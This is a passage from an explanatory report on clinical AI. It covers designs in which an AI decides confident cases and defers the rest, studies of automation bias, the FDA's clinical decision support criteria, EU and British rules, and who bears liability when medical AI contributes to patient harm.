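### A fourth option: the AI decides some cases and defers the rest

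A clinic can combine the designs by letting the AI decide the cases it handles well and defer the others to a clinician. An early example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) proposed for choosing between an AI's reading of an image and a clinician's. For each past case it learns from, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. It uses these to learn at which scores the AI is more reliable than the clinicians. For a new case, it uses the AI's answer if the score is in that range and defers to a clinician if it isn't.

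On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than two human readers with arbitration. It missed the same share of cancers and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

The error model shows where such gains come from. Suppose the AI decides the 7,000 cases in which it is most confident and defers the other 3,000:

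| | AI's errors | Clinician's errors without AI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 confident cases | 200 | 600 | AI |
| 3,000 uncertain cases | 550 | 400 | Clinician |
| All 10,000 cases | 750 | 1,000 | |

The combined system makes 200 + 400 = 600 errors, fewer than any of the three basic designs in the first example, and clinicians read only 3,000 cases. It makes fewer errors only because most of the AI's errors are in the uncertain group. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the 7,000 cases it decides would contain 70% of its errors (525), and the other 3,000 would contain 30% of the clinician's (300). The total would be 825, more than if the AI decided every case.

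In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), members of the public judged whether statements were true, with or without help from an AI. The AI's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. People alone were right 68.9% of the time, people who always saw the AI's rating 72.3%, and the AI alone about 73.3%. Automating the cases where the AI was confident and giving people the rest raised accuracy to 74.9%, or 74.7% if people didn't see the AI's rating. So nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases rather than from advising people on theirs. The updated paper estimates that with a leading 2026 model in place of GPT-4o, dividing the cases would be only negligibly better than automating them all.

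*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) found a different result using 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI alone, radiologists alone, and radiologists with AI were each right about 92% of the time. Software that learned to choose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better. When it could also choose a radiologist with AI, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of the decisions going to humans.

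This seems to conflict with the finding that few cases should go to a radiologist using AI. The dataset is small, and Sun and colleagues merged the radiologists' readings into a single average reader, so the 97.5% needs confirmation. However, the software did just as well when given only the disease in question. If that holds up, a hospital could get much of the benefit from a fixed list of findings for the AI to handle alone, without judging the AI's confidence on each image.

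### Confident errors and the effect of being deferred to

Deferral can't catch an error that the AI makes with high confidence, and general-purpose models make many of these. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that can interpret images on slices of brain scans. Each model had to answer whether there was a tumor or other gross abnormality and give its confidence from 0 to 100. For patients who had been treated for brain tumors, no model had a confidence threshold above which at most 5% of its answers were wrong, even though the researchers could choose the threshold after seeing the results. When they allowed 10% errors, the best model could decide 24.4% of the slices and the others at most 2.5%.

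One model's average confidence was 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that wasn't there. Rescaling the confidence scores can't fix this, because a threshold works only if right answers rank above wrong ones. Testing on healthy volunteers could also be badly misleading. Two models looked safe in those tests largely because they seldom reported an abnormality, and both were among the models that missed the most abnormalities in patients.

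These were fairly small, openly available models that performed poorly at the task and were given one slice at a time, so stronger systems may do better. CoDoC also uses scores from specialized software and checks them against past cases, which is safer than trusting a chatbot's stated confidence without checking it. But LLMs answering medical questions in text have a similar problem. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reviewers judged that a clinician would have declined to answer, or asked for more information, on 38 of 49 altered questions. The models abstained on only 5 of those 38.

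Even when the AI defers in the right cases, the clinician may not decide them as well as she would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians and cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced every wrong score, and a few right ones, with a message that the model was deferring to them. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's score was wrong or withheld:

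| | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's wrong score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Clinicians did better when the AI deferred than when it showed a wrong score, mainly because they gave fewer unneeded treatments. But when it deferred, they missed more needed treatments than they did with no AI. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Experience may help, since the increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and only 2 points among those who had.

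Studies that replay old cases, including those of CoDoC and of Sun and colleagues, can't detect this effect, because the clinicians made their decisions without knowing that an AI would defer to them. In the error model, if deferral made clinicians wrong a fifth more often in the 3,000 uncertain cases, total errors would rise from 600 to 680, which would remove most of the advantage over automatic advice.

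Another approach uses disagreement between the human and the AI instead of the AI's confidence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favors having the two judge each case independently and then combining their answers. In the first example, the clinician and the AI would disagree in 1,150 of the 10,000 cases, with only the AI right in 700 and only the clinician right in 450. If a second clinician settled those cases and was right 80% of the time, 230 errors would remain, plus the 300 that the first clinician and the AI share. The total of 530 is lower than with deferral, and the method catches errors the AI makes with high confidence as easily as those it makes with low confidence. But one clinician has to read all 10,000 cases, and a second has to read 1,150 of them.

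## How regulators separate advice from autonomous action

In the US, some AI that advises doctors can reach clinics without FDA review because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Whether a product is excluded depends on the data it uses, who receives its advice and whether that person can check the reasoning, but not on its error rate.

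### Four criteria for avoiding device rules

Software must meet all four criteria to escape regulation as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for developers, gives dozens of examples on both sides, including these:

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | Uses a radiologist's written report | Analyzes the X-ray itself |
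| 2. Displays, analyzes or prints medical information | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses a continuous stream of glucose readings |
| 3. Supports a health care professional's decision | Lists treatment options for a doctor | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis of the advice | Shows the studies behind each recommended drug | Ranks drugs without showing the studies |

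Small changes can move a product across the line. For the woman with the urinary infection, the FDA's examples suggest roughly the following, assuming that her doctor can check the basis of any advice:

| What the software does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Warns the doctor that the antibiotic interacts with warfarin | Not a device |
| Recommends one specific antibiotic for the doctor to consider | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
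| Also analyzes raw data from a laboratory instrument to identify the infection | Device |
| Raises an alarm that she may have sepsis | Device |
| Recommends the antibiotic to her instead of to a doctor | Device |

On-request consultation and automatic advice can both be exempt, because none of the criteria concerns who starts the software. An autonomous system can't meet the third criterion, because it replaces the professional's judgment.

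A system like AI Consult, which looks for anything wrong with a visit, would be hard to classify. Its advice against an unnecessary antibiotic resembles the FDA's exempt examples, but a red alert about an infant with low oxygen resembles the sepsis alarm. When a product has both exempt and device functions, the FDA assesses the device function. This rule is awkward to apply to an LLM because the same model and instructions produce both kinds of output.

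### What the January 2026 guidance changed

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. The new version still treats a single answer as failing the third criterion. But the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The FDA extends the same leniency to some risk scores. Without FDA review, software can use a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to estimate her risk of future cardiovascular events, but not her risk over the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it's unclear which time frames in between would be acceptable.

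It's also unclear when only one option is "clinically appropriate," as the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes. Several antibiotics would often be reasonable for a urinary infection, yet the FDA's examples of software it treats leniently include software that recommends a specific one.

Developers can now give doctors a less detailed explanation of how the software works, with the most relevant information first. Software for urgent decisions remains outside the exemption. The FDA used to exclude it mainly under the third criterion and now does so under the fourth, which makes little practical difference.

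FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." Covington does not consider them a fundamental shift, because the FDA kept most of its existing policies. The FDA could withdraw its leniency toward products that give a single answer, so companies that build products around that policy take a risk.

### Will a clinician who can check the reasoning do so?

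The fourth criterion depends on what the software enables a doctor to do, whether or not she does it. In one of the FDA's examples, a program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It isn't a device, because it provides the full study reports and identifies those that best match the patient. In another example, a program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but doesn't provide the reports or identify the best matches. It is a device, even though a doctor who never opens a study might use both programs identically.

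Experiments give little reason to assume that doctors will check AI advice carefully. In the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan also did worse when GPT-4o's advice contained planted errors. Both experiments used written cases, with no patient waiting for urgent treatment.

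According to the FDA's guidance, automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the doctor has too little time to consider other information. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues partly supports this. Time pressure made the experts' reversals less accurate but not more frequent.

Doctors are often short of time even when the decision isn't urgent. AI Consult produced about 7.5 responses per visit in the 2025 study. If checking the basis of each response took one minute, a clinician who saw 20 patients a day would spend two and a half hours on it.

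LLMs make the fourth criterion harder to apply because they can write a convincing rationale that doesn't reflect how they arrived at their answer. The doctor can still check whether a cited guideline supports the advice, but the rationale may not show that the model overlooked the warfarin. The guidance hardly mentions AI. It lists machine learning as one of several methods a developer might describe, and doesn't explain how a chatbot could meet the criteria.

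The preference for lists of options may backfire. Limited evidence from the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues suggests that doctors are more likely to follow an AI's wrong first choice when it gives them a list than when it gives them step-by-step reasoning.

A better test would measure how often clinicians reject wrong recommendations. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets the fourth criterion. Developers could include wrong recommendations in these tests, but the guidance doesn't call for this.

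### What an autonomous diagnostic has to show

When the FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018, it created a category called retinal diagnostic software, with requirements that also apply to later products of this type. The maker must:

- document the algorithm, its hazards and the cameras it needs
- measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the conditions in which clinics will use the product
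- measure how much the results vary with the person taking the photographs and with the camera
- provide training and test whether it works
- set out which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness

These requirements address real problems. At the German diabetes hospital, for example, the share of usable photographs depended heavily on the examiner's experience. Later products can take a shorter route called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

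A product doesn't have to be autonomous to be a device. A list of intended uses from the industry association AdvaMed (2025) includes both IDx-DR and GI Genius, which highlights possible polyps for a doctor during a colonoscopy. Both analyze images, so both fail the first criterion. Their difference in autonomy affects what evidence their makers need. The maker of GI Genius mainly has to show how well doctors perform with the software, while the maker of IDx-DR has to show that it is accurate enough to use without a doctor's interpretation.

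FDA authorization doesn't mean a product has improved patients' health. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorized, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three using outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. An accuracy study may be enough for a device that only measures something on a scan, but it is less reassuring for a system that decides who sees a specialist.

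### The FDA's plans for generative AI

By September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The LLM tools that doctors already use therefore lack FDA authorization. Some meet the four criteria, while others may fall in areas where the FDA has chosen not to act or hasn't made its position clear.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate these tools. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't change any policy. It would assess risk by how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be and by what the software does. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of what the software does: giving information, directing someone toward an action, acting under a professional's supervision and acting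 fully autonomously.

Lenz explains that a wrong output is more likely to cause harm as autonomy increases, because fewer people can stop it. That is true of each wrong output, but it doesn't account for correct advice that clinicians reject. In the error model, those rejections are why a sufficiently accurate autonomous system made fewer errors than automatic advice. A regulator that considered only the AI's mistakes would still rate the autonomous system as riskier.

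The FDA is also considering an evaluation modeled on how doctors qualify. A product would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety. The developer would then confirm its performance in a more realistic setting, such as shadow mode or interviews with patient actors. This suits a general-purpose LLM better than a single accuracy figure, since nobody can test every question a doctor might ask. But states traditionally license doctors while the FDA regulates products, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's job.

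Some generative AI can already reach patients through an FDA pilot called TEMPO. The FDA doesn't intend to require premarket authorization for selected products offered through a Medicare program for chronic disease, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). One selected product, Cadence's HypertensionOS, helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that participating companies must collect and report data on how their products perform in practice.

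### Billing categories and the AI prescriber bill

American clinicians bill for their work using CPT codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. The AMA sorts AI services into three categories, with definitions in the AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* and the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025):

| Category | What the software does | Does a clinician interpret the result? | Possible example |
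|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analyzing it or drawing conclusions | Yes | Marking a spot on a mammogram |
| Augmentative | Analyzes or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful output | Yes | Giving the spot a malignancy score |
| Autonomous | Interprets the data and reaches a conclusion | No | Testing for diabetic retinopathy |

The categories describe who does the interpretive work, but not whose decision takes effect. They are meant to keep codes from attributing software's work to a physician. The original 2022 version divided autonomous AI into three levels. At the lowest, a physician still had to act on the software's conclusion, so software at that level is closer to an adviser than to a system that sends a prescription by itself. The panel that maintains the codes approved sharper definitions in 2026 but kept the core structure, according to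 the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House on January 7, 2025, would go further and change federal law so that AI could qualify to prescribe drugs. The AI would need permission from the state and some form of FDA authorization, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*. In July 2026, the bill was still in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

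Even if the bill passed, an LLM that prescribes would need FDA authorization as well as state permission to qualify. Utah's waivers relax only state rules, and the FDA hasn't authorized any generative AI device.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least a class IIa device, and is class IIb or III if those decisions could cause serious harm or death. An independent organization, called a notified body, must assess products in these classes before companies can sell them. The same rules apply to on-request consultation, automatic advice and autonomous systems if the maker intends the software for medical use.

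The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit each device's risks and autonomy. The people overseeing a device must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it.

When AI gives advice, whether on request or automatically, the clinician can carry out much of the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires in each case. She needs to understand what the AI can't assess and be free to reject its answer. With an autonomous system, people have to monitor its performance across many cases and intervene when something goes wrong. For example, a screening service might track how many women the AI flags, check a sample of those it clears and suspend it after a faulty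 update. Article 14 doesn't require a person to sign off each medical result. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The AI Act originally set them to start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Device certification already allows some autonomous use. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the German company Vara received certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast screening exams without direct review by a radiologist. This allows more autonomy than the MASAI trial, in which at least one radiologist read every scan.

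Britain regulates diagnostic software under its own medical device rules and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Even when a device is approved for sale there, hospitals may not be allowed to use it autonomously. In April 2026, Britain still required a human to sign every radiology report, even if a hospital used software certified to report normal X-rays by itself.

### Are the rules too loose or too strict?

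Critics who want more oversight worry that generative AI is reaching doctors and patients without independent testing. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." Companies focus on uses that don't trigger device rules, such as administrative work. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial health chatbots among the more dangerous uses. Owens also says vendors don't always keep their products working well after hospitals buy them.

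Gonzalez and Newberger, who work with device companies, agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether the 2026 changes put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score or likely diagnosis can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated it.

Other critics objected that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that Congress hadn't written into the law, and that these conditions held back useful tools. According to Covington, the critics included the chairman of the Senate health committee. Their best example was the single-answer rule, because if a patient has only one suitable treatment, adding unsuitable alternatives to avoid regulation doesn't make the advice safer.

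Unclear rules can also delay useful autonomous products and, at the same time, let advisory products reach the market with little testing. A company that doesn't know what evidence the FDA will want has a reason to keep its product exempt from authorization. Levy Friedman says that nobody wants to be the "guinea pig" for the first generative AI authorization.

The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The trade could bring useful tools to patients sooner, but the monitoring would have to include patients whom the AI has cleared. Complaints and adverse event reports alone would miss many people who went home with an undetected disease.

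## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Suppose the doctor from the opening example treats the woman for a bladder infection and doesn't order a culture. The infection has already reached the woman's kidneys. It spreads to her blood, and she spends two weeks in intensive care. In the United States she could bring three kinds of claim:

| Claim | What she must prove | Where proof is hard |
|---|---|---|
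| Malpractice, against the doctor | The doctor gave worse care than a competent doctor in the same field would have, and this caused the injury | Experts may disagree about what a competent doctor would have done |
| Negligence, against the clinic | The clinic was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the AI, and this caused the injury | There are few norms yet for what a careful clinic does, and the evidence is in the clinic's own files |
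| Product liability, against the maker | The AI had a defect or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused the injury | Courts have often treated medical software as a service rather than a product, and a wrong answer doesn't prove a defect |

A clinic can also be liable for malpractice by a doctor it employs, even if the clinic itself did nothing wrong.

The patient has to show that each element of her claim is more likely true than not, which can be a harsh rule for causation. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients like her, 100 develop a bloodstream infection if the doctor treats the wrong disease, and 60 would develop one even with the right treatment. The mistake accounts for 40 of the 100 infections, so there is only a 40% chance that it caused hers. Her claim could therefore fail even if the doctor was plainly careless. Some states let patients claim for the lost chance of a better outcome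 instead.

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly have to work from these general rules.

### The same missed diagnosis under each design

If the clinic had an on-request tool and the doctor never opened it, the woman's lawyer could argue that a careful doctor would have consulted it. That argument is probably weak today, because courts compare the doctor with her competent peers, many of whom still diagnose urinary infections without AI, and usually protect a doctor who follows a respectable older practice. But the standard can change, and *Artificial Intelligence in Head and Neck Surgical Oncology* warns that surgeons may face liability for failing to adopt better tools as well as for relying on flawed ones. A clinic rule that doctors must consult the AI about every fever would also help the woman's case.

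The patient would still have to prove that consulting the AI would have changed her treatment. In the error model's first example, the AI is right in 70% of the cases that the doctor gets wrong, and the doctor follows it in 60% of those, so a consultation would have had only a 42% chance of correcting the mistake. The doctor probably couldn't argue that she would have carelessly ignored good advice, so 70% may be the fairer figure. But that figure assumes that the doctor would have mentioned the fever to the AI. The maker may also have replaced the model by the time of a trial.

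If a doctor asks an AI for advice and gets a wrong answer, she is still responsible for following advice that a competent doctor would have rejected. A log of the chat would show what she typed. If she failed to mention the patient's fever, that would hurt her defense and help the AI maker's.

With automatic advice, the clinic's software may have recorded that a warning about the kidneys appeared and that the doctor closed it. Such records could be very damaging, since physicians in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult judged the clinician's response unjustified for 716 of 1,000 red alerts. The doctor could answer that it was her twentieth warning that morning and that most of the others were useless, which would turn attention to the clinic that kept the software running. If no warning appeared, the doctor is still liable for anything a competent doctor would have noticed unaided.

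The maker of an advisory system can point out that the doctor made the decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

That defense doesn't work for an autonomous system, because no doctor decided the case. The woman could sue the clinic if it used the system outside its scope of use or ignored a broken feed of laboratory results. To win against the maker, she would normally have to show a defect, which is hard because even a system that works as intended makes mistakes. IDx-DR missed about 13% of people with the disease in its pivotal trial, and the FDA authorized it knowing this. A patient whose disease it misses may have received the product that the maker described. Patients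 of human doctors have a similar problem, since a reasonable mistake isn't malpractice.

FDA review can also block a claim. In 2008, the U.S. Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most demanding route bars most state-law claims that a device is unsafe. In 1996, the Court had allowed such claims against a device that went through the easier 510(k) route. It hasn't ruled on the route IDx-DR took, which is for new kinds of lower-risk devices.

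### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Since real verdicts are rare, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether she had met her duty of care. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors learned about an AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*:

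| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality she missed. When the AI had missed it too, this had no clear effect on their judgment unless they also learned how rarely the AI misses abnormalities. Learning this helped her case, and may have done so by making the abnormality seem hard to find.

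Telling jurors that half the AI's alerts are false removed the penalty for disagreeing with it in the brain bleed case, but had less effect in the lung cancer case. A rate that high is ordinary when a disease is rare, and jurors who hear it learn that radiologists must dismiss many alerts. But if only 5% of an AI's alerts were false, telling the jury could well hurt a radiologist who had overruled one.

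In a follow-up published in March 2026, the same researchers tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. They had 282 people read about the same brain bleed case. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it.

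According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when she read it first without the AI and then with it. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so the second reading may remove most of the added risk of being found liable. It isn't clear whether jurors cared more that she looked twice or that she first looked without the AI. The study didn't test two readings in a case where the AI had missed the bleed too.

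Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes practices longer but should lower legal risk. In the trial by Everett's group, physicians did somewhat better on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's opinion first. A hospital that protects doctors in court by having them answer before they see the AI's opinion might therefore get slightly worse diagnoses.

Another experiment suggests that jurors don't simply punish every doctor who rejects AI advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge a doctor whose patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was,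 from 1 to 7:

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose the patient got | US laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who went against both the AI and standard care. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it got similar ratings. This finding bears on legal scholars' worry that malpractice law would stop doctors from following good but unconventional AI advice. The German physicians' ratings are relevant because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. However, the 248 physicians came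 from four academic hospitals and may not resemble those experts. The answers also date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes toward AI may have changed since.

None of these experiments reproduces a trial. Participants read a short description of a case and answered alone, without hearing opposing experts or debating with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate settlements partly by predicting what a jury would do, so even a rough prediction can affect how much a patient receives.

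### The incentive to follow the AI

If a radiologist disagrees with the AI and is wrong, the patient's lawyer will use the disagreement against her. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this makes disagreeing too risky. When radiologists go along with the AI for that reason, patients face anxiety and extra tests.

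Suppose a radiologist reviews 1,000 scans that the AI has flagged, thinks they are all normal, and is wrong about ten. If she clears them all, three of the ten patients might take her to trial. At the rates in the first brain bleed experiment, she would lose about 2.2 of those three cases, compared with 1.7 if there had been no AI. If she orders another test for everyone, she avoids the lawsuits and the ten patients get the right diagnosis. But the other 990 have a test they don't need, and she doesn't pay for any of the tests.

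Whether this pressure harms patients overall depends on how good the AI is. Suppose fear of a lawsuit makes clinicians in the error model accept 80% of right advice instead of 60%, and 60% of wrong advice instead of 30%:

| How often the AI is wrong when the clinician would be right | Error rate without legal pressure | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
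| 2% | 6.3% | 5.5% |

The mock-juror experiments suggest that radiologists face legal pressure to follow the AI, which reduces errors if the AI is good enough. But the pressure is much stronger when the AI flags a scan than when it clears one, because few patients sue over an unnecessary test. It therefore probably increases testing more than it improves diagnosis.

### Does the clinician in the loop just take the blame?

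In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe an endocrinologist who thinks a cyst on a thyroid scan is harmless, while the AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI was right. They argue that requiring a clinician to review AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who can't reliably catch the errors of complex systems while also caring for patients.

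The law professor W. Nicholson Price similarly argues that most clinicians lack the time and expertise to evaluate an AI, and that automation bias weakens their checks even when they try, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. A doctor is also unlikely to spot some faults by looking at a single case. One algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognize features of that hospital's surroundings.

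Price wants regulators to give clinicians narrow, well-defined duties for now. In the longer run, he wants developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight and experts to audit random samples of its work. This approach would suit autonomous systems well, and it would also show more accurately how advisory systems perform when busy doctors rarely check them.

The experiments on automation bias support much of this criticism, but they don't show that a clinician's check is worthless. In the error model's first example, the clinician stops 315 of the AI's 450 new errors. How well she checks also depends on conditions that a hospital can change. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A doctor with three seconds per order lacks at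 least the time, regardless of the terms of her contract.

One argument for holding a doctor responsible is that a patient needs a person who answers for her care. A named doctor can explain what happened, correct the treatment and lose her license if she was reckless. Software can't lose a license, and *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains the AMA's policy that AI can't hold one. In the 2026 review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible even when AI improves her performance. Two pointed out that vendors and workflow designers increasingly influence her decisions.

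Both sides can be right, because being accountable to a patient is different from being liable for every error. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* defines accountability as the duty to explain and document what one did, and liability as the legal consequences of harm. A named doctor could remain in charge and accountable to the woman with the infection, while the software's maker paid for a fault that no doctor could have detected.

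### Should the maker pay?

The case for holding the maker liable is strongest for autonomous systems. The maker knows most about how the system fails, can fix a fault in every clinic at once, and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. But the clinic is better placed to prevent harm caused by taking poor photographs or losing track of patients whose cases the AI deferred.

The AMA holds that accountability should fall on whoever can best understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). Its October 2026 framework gives physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). In the framework, the AMA also criticizes indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable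 when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Such a clause in a vendor's contract can make the hospital cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit.

In November, the AMA went further and called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular AI, the AMA wants that organization to be responsible for harmful errors. This seems fair to a doctor who had no choice. But the AMA represents physicians, and a shield alone could leave a patient with nobody to sue if the AI's maker is bankrupt or protected by its license agreement. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, which would reduce that risk.

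Makers currently differ a lot in how much responsibility they take for harm. Digital Diagnostics, which sells the eye system IDx-DR, accepts liability by contract and carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah, has also obtained malpractice insurance. But *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that device makers often disclaim legal risk, which the clinician continues to carry. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a *Newsweek* summit that health systems and the leading AI companies are in a standoff over who will be responsible for AI agents. Anderson said the health care provider is currently responsible in most US states.

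Insurance also doesn't guarantee that every injured patient will be paid. The patient usually still has to prove her claim, and the policy will have limits and exclusions. Makers are cautious because a payout can be very large compared with what they charge. One payout of $200,000 would equal the revenue from 50,000 Doctronic renewals at $4 each. If an eye test missed 128 people per 10,000 tested, and one in a hundred of those missed won $200,000, its maker would need about $26 per test to cover the payouts.

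Liability could also depend on how much the AI does. *When physicians and AI work together, who is accountable?* (2026), published in *Nature* in July, proposes staging AI's role in a patient's care by its size to help identify who is responsible when care fails. If a similar scheme used Liu and Liu's levels, the doctor might carry most of the liability at A1, where she writes the order herself, while the maker and the clinic might carry most of it at A3, where the software sends the order.

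The difficult level is A2, where the doctor approves an order the software has prepared. A staging system based only on whether someone clicked "approve" would treat a careful review the same as releasing forty orders at once. It would also give makers a reason to add an approval button that protects them more than it protects the patient.

### The EU's new product liability rules and Britain's gap

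The European Union is making it easier to sue the makers of medical AI. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them.

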